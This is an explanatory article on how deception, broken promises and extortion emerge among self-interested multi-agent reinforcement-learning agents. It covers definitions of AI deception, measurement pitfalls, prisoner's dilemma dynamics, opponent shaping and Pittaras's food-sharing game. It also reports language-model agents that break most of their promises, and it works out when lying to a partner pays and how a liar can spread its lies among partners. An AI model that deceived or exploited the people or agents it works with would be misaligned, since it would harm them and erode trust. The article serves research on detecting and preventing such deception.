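# How betrayal and deception emerge among self-interested agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning games

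## What counts as betrayal in a game between learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers often give each agent its own reward and place the agents in games where all of them would do better by sharing information or keeping agreements. Sometimes the agents learn to do so. In other games, or in the same game with different settings, they learn to send a partner false information or to break an agreement once the partner has done its part. Researchers who study these betrayals draw on game theory and on biologists' work on animal signals. Much of the interest in the subject comes from AI safety, since a system that gains by misleading its partners might also gain by misleading people.

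### Learning from reward

At each time step an agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Where agents can communicate, sending a message is also an action. The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over many games, policy-gradient methods directly adjust the network's parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more probable and actions followed by a low return less so. The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, called by far the most popular choice in research on learned communication. The update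 has no term for whether a message is true, so if a false message tends to come before a high return, the algorithm makes that message more likely, as it would any other action.

It is harder to decide what counts as betrayal when the other agents are also learning. Chelărescu (2021) explains in *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of the field, that each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. Some experimenters avoid this problem by holding one agent's policy fixed while another trains against it, but the fixed agent then cannot learn to distrust a liar.

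*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys experiments in which the symbols agents send each other start out meaningless and acquire meaning through play. A message cannot be false until sender and receiver share a convention for reading it, so anyone who wants to count lies has to fix a convention beforehand or wait for one to form.

### Cooperative games with selfish players

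Chelărescu classifies games by how the players' interests align. In pure-motive games, their interests coincide completely or conflict completely. In mixed-motive games, the players gain by cooperating, but each can sometimes gain more at another's expense. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners who both reason selfishly serve two years each, one year more than if both had kept silent. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* adds that outside such textbook games, cooperating and defecting are usually long sequences of actions that an agent has to learn, rather than single choices. An experimenter must then decide which sequences count as cooperation and which as defection.

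The word "cooperative" covers two different arrangements in this literature. In the representative studies that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, all agents share one reward, so a lie that lowers the listener's reward lowers the speaker's equally. In other games, working together raises the reward everyone can get, but each agent still receives its own. These games allow for self-interested agents, meaning agents trained only on their own reward, with no weight on what others receive. Such an agent will cooperate for as long as cooperating brings it the highest return.

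### Four things that are easily confused

An agent defects when it chooses the action that benefits itself but reduces the joint benefit, whether or not it has communicated with the others. For example, an agent defects if it picks every apple from a shared tree when leaving the last few would have let more grow.

A false report is a message that misstates a fact the sender can observe. For example, the sender sees food on tile 2 but signals that it is on tile 4.

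An agent breaks a promise when it violates what it said or agreed it would do. *Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* (2022), a set of project slides, describes a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows its own payoffs for both rounds but not the other's. If both cooperate throughout, they finish with 9 and 10 points. If they agree to take turns, with player 1 defecting in the first round and player 2 in the second, they finish with 11 and 12. Defecting as agreed therefore betrays nobody, and here it helps both players. But if player 1 defects again in the second round, breaking the agreement, then by the payoffs on the slides its total rises from 11 to 12 and player 2's falls from 12 to 6.

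Deception means causing another agent to act on a false belief, to one's own advantage, and it does not require language. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a small war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent that wants to attack only a weak signaller sees which it does. The weak signaller defends, so the opponent believes it is strong and does not attack.

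Betrayal is a false report or a broken promise that harms a partner who relied on it. A false report that the partner ignores is not betrayal, and neither is the bluff in the war game, because the opponent had no report or promise to rely on. A promise broken openly is still a betrayal, even though nobody is deceived when it happens.

### Why intention is the hard part

Definitions of deception vary a good deal, when authors give one at all. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games offered no formal definition. They themselves start from the one that Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). By that definition an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions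 hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is purely behavioural here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would act differently had it observed φ to be false. Intention is defined similarly. S intends an outcome if some other policy would be just as good for S were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

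The war game satisfies all three conditions when φ is "the signaller is strong". If the signaller is weak, its opponent holds a false belief, because the opponent acts just as it would if it saw that the signaller was strong, and would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, so a weak signaller gets 2 points if it defends and 1 if it retreats and is attacked. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get all 3 points. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.

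The third condition is weaker than it looks, because an agent whose behaviour never responds to φ does not believe φ in this sense. A sender that emits random messages therefore meets the condition, and only the lack of intention keeps it from counting as deceptive. Starace and colleagues tighten the condition by requiring that the sender's behaviour would differ if φ were true. This excludes the random sender, but it also seems to exclude the war-game bluffer, who defends whether weak or strong.

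Much therefore depends on intention, which is hard to attribute to a trained network. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, acknowledge that ascribing intent to artificial agents is contentious and that no definition is generally accepted. They propose testing for intent by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. Their reinforcement-learning example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right end of the level. An agent trained on such levels collects the coins, but when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. By this test, it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

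A lie could also be a fixed response to some cue, even if the policy earned reward through a partner's false belief in every training game. Researchers could test what training rewarded by retraining the agent in a game where the partner reacts the same way whether or not the agent lies. If the lying stopped, that would suggest it had been rewarded for its effect on the partner. The test would reveal less about the finished network, because the change in behavior would come from the retraining.

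In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) sort such cases into three levels taken from animal research. Deception can be passive, like a stick insect's camouflage, conditioned, like a dog whining at the door because whining has led to the garden before, or tactical, like a poker player's bluff, which is chosen for its effect on another mind. Distinguishing conditioned from tactical deception takes experiments that vary the target's beliefs, for instance by giving the dog an owner who is plainly sceptical. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect that a model trained by reinforcement in a narrow environment will more often have learned conditioned deception than tactical deception, which is a reasonable guess for most agents in grid games too.

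Some definitions of deception don't require intention. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own and responds rationally to it in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) instead reserves the word for agents that keep an accurate private representation of what they misrepresent. The first, functional definition is enough to judge whether a partner lost out and whether the sender gained. Claiming that an agent planned its lie requires evidence that it had such a private representation. In many of these games the sender observes the true state, but its network may not use that observation.

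### Armstrong's proposal

In this line of work, the idea of deliberately producing betrayal to study it dates to a 2021 proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. He wanted to use XLand, a DeepMind system for generating many competitive and cooperative games, to train agents that would first learn to communicate and cooperate, and then to mislead and betray each other. Researchers could then use the examples of betrayal to try to define the concept and get the agents to avoid it.

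Armstrong distinguished open betrayal, which the victim notices, from hidden betrayal, which it does not, and thought the hidden kind more interesting. An agent may avoid open betrayal only because its partners would retaliate or stop trusting it. These reasons don't apply when nobody will discover the betrayal, so an agent that also avoids hidden betrayal would have something closer to a moral value.

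Which kind an act is depends on what the victim can observe. Player 2 in the two-round dilemma sees the broken agreement in the second round's result. A forager that arrives at an empty tile knows the directions were wrong, but not whether its partner lied or the message got garbled. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) builds the forager's situation into a game in which each agent can see only the other's food. Pittaras credits Armstrong with the proposal behind the game. The 2022 slides list this game, the two-round dilemma, and a third game, then unfinished, in which agents also choose their partners.

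### Turning betrayal into a number

To plot betrayal during training, an experimenter needs a rule that a program can apply to every message. The most direct rule compares the message with the true state. Pittaras looks at the tile rated highest in the sender's message and counts a betrayal if that tile holds no food. The rule uses the message before the game distorts it, so the distortion does not count against the sender.

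Under this rule, a sender that has learned nothing appears to betray its partner often. Pittaras's grid has five tiles, so a sender that picks tiles at random "betrays" its partner in 80% of rounds if one tile holds food, and in 60% if two do. A betrayal rate of 80% could therefore come from an untrained network or from a sender that has learned to lie and does so in four rounds out of five. A liar's messages depend on where the food is, because a sender can't reliably name an empty tile without using that knowledge. An experimenter can check for this dependence by shuffling the messages among rounds and recomputing the betrayal rate. If the rate doesn't change, the messages carried no information about the food.

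*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model agents. One agent reports the values of grid cells to another, then chooses its own cells. The experiment flags a whole four-round run if even one reported value is wrong. This inflates the figures, because an agent that misreports in 10% of rounds, independently each time, would have 34% of its runs flagged. More usefully, the paper also tabulates which false value replaced which true one in all 72 false reports, and the replacements are not random.

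When agents make agreements, the experimenter can compare their actions with the terms, for example by testing whether they defect more than they agreed to, as proposed in the 2022 slides. The terms must be clear enough to check, and the comparison must allow for accidents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) flip each intended action with probability 0.1 and record the intention, so they can tell a betrayal from an accident. The partner sees only the resulting action.

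The third rule compares what an agent says it will do with what it does next. Tirapongprasert and colleagues apply it to language models that they instruct to be benevolent, neutral or deceptive in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, the neutral ones 1.1% and the benevolent ones none. The 84% is hard to interpret, because an agent that promised cooperation in every round, whatever it meant to do, would break its promises exactly as often as it defected. The deceptive agents came close to doing this, promising cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated.

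In the same experiment, Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured mutual information, which is how much a message reduces uncertainty about the sender's next action. It was about 0.5 bits for the benevolent and neutral agents and 0.02 for the deceptive ones, and they interpret a value near zero as lying. But random messages also give zero, and an agent that always announced the opposite of its next action would score as high as a perfectly honest one, because its messages would be just as informative.

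A raw mismatch rate also counts minor and serious acts alike. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents declared whom they would attack next turn in a game about shared resources. About 44% of declarations proved false when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65% when they did. Most of these were empty threats or attacks on a target other than the one announced. The clearest betrayal, promising peace and then attacking, made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

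None of the three rules establishes that the receiver used the message. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games with random payoffs and a message channel, and found that messages predicted the sender's next action. They then replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. On the smallest games, the score for agreement between message and action barely changed, from 0.202 to 0.198, although the messages could no longer influence the receiver. The agreement arose because the network used the same internal layers to produce actions and messages; with separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling, where messages relate to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where they change what the receiver does. Betrayal requires positive listening, because the partner must have relied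 on the message. Researchers can test for this by altering the message and checking whether the partner acts differently.

An agent that misleads by silence, or by a well-chosen truth, scores zero on all of these counts.

### Better off than whom?

Even if the measurement is sound and an agent does deceive its partner, whether the deception benefits the agent depends on which honest performance is the baseline. Suppose agents A and B tell each other where food is, and B, having trained alongside a sometimes dishonest A, has learned to treat A's messages with some suspicion.

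| Situation | A's food per round | B's food per round |
|---|---|---|
| A lies to B | 5 | 3 |
| A is honest with the same B | 6 | 5 |
| Two agents trained together, both honest | 7 | 7 |

A earns 2 more than the partner it deceived, 1 less than it would have earned by being honest with that partner, and 2 less than a member of an all-honest group. "The deceiver outperforms the honest agent" is therefore true only on the first of these baselines. The last two differ here only because B has grown wary. They coincide in a two-player game where the partner is always honest and trusting, because an honest A would make the group all-honest.

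A deceptive agent can outscore its partner and still earn less than a benevolent agent would in its place. In the prisoner's dilemma of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, with messages allowed, a deceptive agent paired with a neutral one averaged 1.69 points per round to its partner's 1.55. A benevolent agent paired with a neutral one averaged 2.34, about 0.65 more than the deceptive agent, and two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each.

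The war game gives the opposite result. Under its payoffs, a signaller that always defends averages 2.9 points, while one that retreats when weak averages 2.8, so the signaller scores slightly higher by bluffing than by being honest. Comparing its score with its opponent's would mean little, because the two play different roles and are scored on different scales.

Pittaras reports that deceptive agents outperform "honest baselines". The baseline is Bob, the partner being lied to, whose policy Pittaras fixed to be truthful. The learning agent, Alice, earned more than Bob, but the experiment did not measure what she would have earned by telling him the truth.

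## Why does a reward-maximising learner defect on its partner?

Policy-gradient learning depends on comparing what an agent would earn from the same partner by acting differently, a comparison missing from Pittaras's experiment. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns the agent more than cooperating would, even before anyone has sent a message.

### A single round

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (R, the reward for mutual cooperation). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, the punishment for mutual defection). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, the temptation to defect) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

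Suppose one agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Cooperating earns the agent 3q on average, while defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Its expected payoff is therefore

V(p, q) = 3pq + (1 − p)(1 + 4q),

and the gradient in its own probability of cooperating is

∂V/∂p = 3q − (1 + 4q) = −1 − q.

This is −1 against a partner that always defects and −2 against one that always cooperates. It is negative for every q, so each update makes cooperation less likely, and the effect is strongest against the most cooperative partner. Training a neural network adjusts the parameters that produce p rather than p itself, which changes how fast p falls but not whether it falls.

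The partner is learning in the same way. If both start by cooperating half the time, each averages 2.25 points. Every small update would raise an agent's payoff if the partner's policy stayed fixed, but the partner is also cooperating less and less, so both end up near 1 point. If the two agents were trained on the sum of their rewards, the same algorithm would lead them to cooperate, because the gradient of the sum is 3 − 2q, which is positive for every q.

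A reward-maximising learner defects because defecting earns it more than cooperating, whichever action its partner takes. If the partner cooperates, the learner earns 2 points more by defecting than by cooperating, and 5 more than its partner. Once the partner has also learned to defect, the learner still earns 1 point more by defecting, although both agents then earn the same amount, 2 points less than if both cooperated. Only the comparison between the learner's own two actions affects its update.

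Simulated learners sometimes settle on cooperation in one-shot games. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, traced this to too little exploration in Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by acting at random. Agents that start with optimistic estimates can keep cooperating because they rarely try defecting. With enough exploration, the effect disappears.

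### What repetition changes

If the same two agents keep meeting, defecting now can cost points later. The harshest threat is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for ever. Against such a partner, an agent that always cooperates collects R every round, for a return of R/(1 − γ). An agent that defects collects T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

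R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 2/4, or 0.5, with the payoffs above. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. The argument fails if both players know which round is the last, because nothing deters defection in that round. Expecting defection in the last round removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

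Geng and colleagues derive the same threshold for learning agents in a donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. Grim trigger requires a discount factor γ > c/b. They also consider a population in which agents judge each other by reputation. If an agent sees its partner's reputation only a fraction w of the time, and otherwise assumes it is good, the condition tightens to γw > c/b. When b = 2c and w = 1/2, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

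### Why learners miss the cooperative outcome

If both agents already play grim trigger, a discount factor above the threshold makes it worthwhile to keep cooperating. It does not lead them to adopt that strategy, and mutual defection is also stable. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) show in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that, for two independent learners that remember one round, always defecting is an equilibrium whatever the discount factor and exploration rate.

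In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners on a repeated dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. They used a discount factor of 0.96, far above the threshold, which is again 0.5 for these payoffs. Yet over 50 runs the agents averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 payoff for mutual defection.

These agents had exact gradients, so noisy estimates cannot explain the defection. A more likely explanation is that each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. Its gradient accounts for the partner's present policy, but not for how that policy will change in response. A randomly initialised partner has no systematic tendency to answer defection with defection, so early in training defecting does not reduce the agent's later reward on average, however heavily it weights future reward. By the time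 retaliation could matter, both agents may already have stopped cooperating.

Agents that learn by trial and error must sometimes try actions they do not currently rate highest. The partner sees only the action, so it cannot tell an exploratory defection from a deliberate one. Suppose two agents play a version of grim trigger that cooperates only if both cooperated in the previous round, and each picks its move at random in a tenth of rounds. Each then defects by accident 5% of the time, and cooperation breaks down after about ten rounds on average. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds on average.

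A more forgiving strategy, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After an accidental defection, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperating. But one round of punishment is a weak deterrent. Pavlov sustains cooperation only if γ > (T − R)/(R − P), and this ratio equals 1 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, so any discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain.

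With gentler payoffs, independent learners can find Pavlov on their own. Barfuss and Meylahn used payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2, for which Pavlov's threshold is about 0.5 when exploration is rare. Agents reached Pavlov from at most 40–50% of starting points when the randomness was averaged out of their updates. When it was left in, over 80% of runs reached Pavlov, provided the agents were patient and explored and learned slowly enough.

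*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from always defecting to the Pavlov strategy. The proof needs optimistic starting values, little exploration and an agent that plays against a copy of itself. Both players use the same table of values, so when one first tries cooperating after mutual defection, the other does too, and cooperation is rewarded immediately. Two separately trained agents have no such guarantee, although simulations suggest that they often cooperate as well. The claim that independent learners always defect is therefore too strong, but with the payoffs in this example, the easiest way out of defection is unavailable.

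Exploration can also help agents cooperate. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the environment responds to the players' conduct. With weak exploration, about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation. With intermediate exploration, all of them did, because random actions weakened strong preferences for defection. Still more exploration undermined cooperation.

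### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a sequential social dilemma, agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two such games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They played cooperative and defecting policies against each other to measure the payoffs for mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection (P), cooperating with a defector (S) and defecting against a cooperator (T). They then checked that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and that the game gave agents a reason to defect. That reason can be greed (T > R), where an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, or fear (P > S), where an agent does better to defect against a defector than to cooperate with one.

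In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a set delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. This earns nothing directly but leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. If one catches it while the other is close enough, each wolf gets a higher reward than for a lone capture. Here they measured defection by how often wolves hunted alone. Each agent used its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

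After 40 million training steps, agents in Gathering fired at each other more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They rarely fired at each other when apples were plentiful. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was higher and when they could share it from farther apart.

Leibo and colleagues then matched agents from the peaceful settings with agents from the aggressive ones. Most of the Gathering settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. In these, an aggressive agent earned more than a peaceful one would against the same partner, whether that partner was peaceful or aggressive, but two aggressive agents earned less than two peaceful ones. The peaceful agents had learned where there was little shooting, so they may have been unusually easy targets. Aggression might have been less profitable against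 partners with more practice at dodging.

Surprisingly, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games. The repeated-game threshold would suggest the opposite, because in the repeated dilemma the delayed consequence of defecting is the partner's retaliation, so patience favours cooperation. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues think patient agents defected more because shooting brings a reward only later, once the rival is gone and the shooter can collect apples undisturbed. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents had no reason to shoot, because one agent could not pick them all.

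Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, at every level of scarcity according to DeepMind, but led to more joint hunting in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that extra capacity helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, shooting is harder because the agent has to track the other agent and aim, while a peaceful gatherer can almost ignore it. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder because the wolves have to coordinate their movements, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner.

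Agents given a larger store of past experience to learn from defected less in both Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, this is probably because practice improves dodging the beam more than aiming it. In Wolfpack, the wolves had more chances to learn to coordinate.

None of this is betrayal, since the agents made no reports or promises. Gathering is still a standard test, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses it to evaluate policies that language models write as programs. More recent theory shows when patience should support cooperation in games with a changing environment. Geng and colleagues analyse a donation game in which any defection degrades the environment in the next round, lowering the benefit of cooperation from b₁ to b₂ for both agents, including the defector. Only mutual cooperation restores it. Cooperating in both states is stable if γ > c/(b₁ − b₂), even though the agents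 see only the state of the environment and not what their partner did.

### Agents that anticipate their partner's learning

LOLA, a method developed by Foerster and colleagues, accounts for the partner's learning, an approach called opponent shaping. A LOLA agent evaluates its policy against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step. It maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters and Δθ₂ is a step along the partner's own reward gradient. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a policy that makes cooperating more rewarding for the partner than defecting. This would fail in a single round, where the partner's gradient is −1 − p, so cooperating more only strengthens the partner's incentive to defect. But in the repeated game, the agent can make its cooperation conditional on the partner's last move. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned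 tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move, and averaged −1.06 per round. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had not expected the agents to rediscover this strategy.

Independent Q-learners do not settle on tit-for-tat. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gets a higher discounted return by forgiving than by retaliating when the discount factor γ exceeds 2/3.

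An agent can also use opponent shaping to exploit its partner. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners, which averaged −1.99 each, but worse than two LOLA agents, which averaged −1.04 each.

Later shapers have left their partners with lower payoffs. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule called DUOS on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After 50 matches, its partner, an ordinary learner, cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. Those rates give DUOS about 4.4 points per round and its partner about 0.6, which is less than the 1 point the partner would get from mutual defection. When the researchers replayed the matches with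 DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had obtained the cooperation by changing its policy as the partner learned. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also reports a language-model shaper that left its opponent below the mutual-defection payoff.

Against a copy of itself, DUOS ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. It also had the highest average score in a tournament of learning methods on this game, despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. A method that beats its partner by 2.10 points to 1.30 still earns less than one that gets 3 points from mutual cooperation. But in Coin Game, a grid world where agents can take coins at each other's expense, DUOS learned a rule close to plain REINFORCE rather than one that shapes its partner.

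*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how exploitation can turn into cooperation. The best policy against an ordinary learner is extortion, which rewards the learner just enough to keep it cooperating while the extorter takes the larger share. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other towards more cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in stages in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They first trained an agent against random fixed strategies, so that it learned to adapt to its partner within a game. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. When they trained two such extorters against each other, both moved towards cooperation.

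Weis and colleagues also found that agents can learn to cooperate without a special shaping algorithm. Ordinary independent learners came to cooperate when they played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies, but fell into mutual defection when they trained only against another learner. They also fell into mutual defection with the mixed partners if the researchers told them at the start of each game whom they were facing. They then had no need to learn to adapt during play, so their partners could not shape their behaviour.

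## How does a game of sharing food locations make lying pay?

The game that Pittaras published in 2022 lets agents lie by sending each other false directions to food. Agents in Gathering or the repeated prisoner's dilemma can defect but not lie, because they can't send messages. In Pittaras's game, each agent can see where its partner's food is but not where its own is, so it eats only by luck or by following directions. Agents have a reason to lie because food that one fails to find may later appear in the other's grid.

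### The rules

The game extends one from *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020), a study of how agents develop a language. In the original game, a sender sees a goal on a grid and sends a symbol to a receiver, which has to reach the goal without seeing it. Both earn 1 point if the receiver arrives, so the sender cannot gain by misdirecting it. In Pittaras's version, every agent is both sender and receiver, and each keeps the reward from whatever it eats.

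There are N agents, at least two, each with its own grid. They draw on a common pool of at least N food items, and each item has a reward value and a nutrition value. A round goes as follows:

1. The game scatters the remaining food at random over all the grids.
2. The agents take turns in random order. An agent sees every grid except its own, and the messages that other agents have sent about its own.
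3. It sends each of the others a message about where their food is, and probes one tile in its own grid.
4. If the tile holds food, the agent eats it, collects the reward and becomes less hungry. If not, it becomes hungrier.
5. If any food is left, a new round begins. Otherwise the episode ends.

The game adds noise to every message in proportion to the sender's hunger, so a starving agent gives poor directions even if its policy is to tell the truth. *Learning and Penalizing Betrayal* lists this noise as the incentive to cooperate, and the chance of getting the food later as the incentive to betray.

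### What a lie gains

Suppose there is food in Bob's grid and Alice knows where it is. If she tells him, he eats it and it is gone. If she sends him to an empty tile, the food goes back into the pool and has about an even chance of landing in her grid in the next round. If it lands there and Bob is honest, he will tell her where to find it. This is resource contention, which means that what one agent takes is no longer available to the others.

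The figures below for the size of the gain are calculated from the rules, not results that Pittaras reported. The example uses two items, the smallest pool the rules allow for two agents. It assumes the items are equally valuable and ignores hunger for now. Bob always tells the truth and always goes where Alice sends him.

In the first round, Alice finds food unless both items have landed in Bob's grid, so she eats 0.75 items on average, whatever she tells Bob. In the second round, she averages 0.25 items if she has been honest, because there is often no food left, and 0.56 if she has been lying. Over the whole episode, an honest Alice gets one item on average and a lying Alice gets both.

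Alice loses nothing in the round when she lies and gets more food afterwards, so in this simplified game she benefits from lying at any discount factor above zero. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience can sustain cooperation because the partner may retaliate. Bob never retaliates in this game, so the more Alice values later rewards, the more she gains by lying.

Alice gains by misleading Bob only because the food can run out. If the game replaced each item as soon as someone ate it, what Bob ate would not affect the number of items in Alice's grid. She would then gain nothing by misleading him, and would be worse off for doing so once hunger took effect.

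Lying also makes the episode longer. Two items last 1.5 rounds on average when both agents are honest, but 3.3 when Alice always lies. Her food per episode therefore doubles, while her food per round falls slightly, from 0.67 items to 0.60. With a pool of five items, an honest Alice gets 0.79 items per round and 2.5 per episode, while a lying Alice gets 0.76 per round and 5 per episode. Whether lying beats honesty with the same partner therefore depends on whether food is counted per round or per episode. Ordinary training maximises the return within an episode, which favours lying. It does not reward an agent for finishing an episode early and reaching the next pool of food sooner.

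### What hunger costs the liar

Pittaras illustrates the trade-off with two rounds of play. Alice gives Bob false coordinates, so an item in his grid survives and moves to hers in the next round. But she has misled Bob so often that he is hungry, and his hunger corrupts the message that would have told her where the item is, so she goes hungry too.

How soon this happens depends on the noise. In the experiment, Bob's message is a list of five numbers, one for each tile. He enters the food's reward value, v, at the tile where it lies and zero elsewhere. The game then adds to each entry a random number between −h and h, where h is Bob's hunger. At most, the noise lifts an empty tile's entry to h, and at worst it lowers the marked entry to v − h. An empty tile can therefore come out on top only if h > v − h, or

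2h > v.

Each missed meal adds 0.15 to Bob's hunger, h. If the food is worth 0.6, the liar loses nothing when Bob misses two meals, because 2h only reaches 0.6. She can lose when he misses a third, because 2h rises to 0.9.

Even then, the damage is mild. Suppose there is one item in Alice's grid and she probes the tile with the highest entry. Once 2h exceeds v, she finds the food with probability

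s + (1 − s⁵)/5, where s = v/2h.

The first term is the chance that the marked entry stays above h, higher than any empty tile's entry can be. The second is the chance that it falls within the empty tiles' range but is still the highest. For food worth 0.6, Alice finds the right tile 84% of the time after Bob has missed three meals, 69% after four and 53% after six. Guessing would give 20%. The noise hides less valuable food first. The location of an item worth 0.2 becomes uncertain after one missed meal, while that of an item worth 0.9 becomes uncertain only after the fourth.

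With this noise, and with both items worth 0.6, an Alice who always lies needs about 3.8 rounds to collect the two items instead of 3.3. She still collects both, because the published rules do not limit the number of rounds and she has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly even when the message is useless. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, always lying is worth about 1.97 items to her and always being honest about 1. At these settings, hunger delays the liar but does not make honesty the better policy. Honesty might be better if episodes had a time limit, or if hunger rose much faster and Alice discounted the future more heavily.

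Alice could also keep Bob's directions usable by feeding him now and then. If a meal lowers hunger by its nutrition value, one item worth 0.6 makes up for four missed meals. Pittaras suggests studying a subtler strategy in future work, in which an agent saves the food with the highest reward for itself and leaves its partner the most nutritious food. The partner stays well fed and gives clear directions. The experiment's scoring rule would not count this strategy as betrayal, because every message would lead to food.

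### Spreading lies among several partners

With more than two agents, a liar can rotate its victims so that none gets too hungry to be useful. Pittaras also suggests that it might lie mainly to agents that already give poor directions, since it loses less by starving them further.

Each lie is worth less with more agents. Suppose Alice lies only to Bob, and everyone else gets good directions and eats whatever lands in their grid. An item she keeps from Bob may next land in her grid, in Bob's again, or in the grid of another agent, who eats it. With N agents, her chance of eventually eating the item is 1/(N − 1), which is 1 with two agents, 1/2 with three and 1/4 with five. She could raise her chance by lying to everyone, but then everyone who gives her directions would go hungry.

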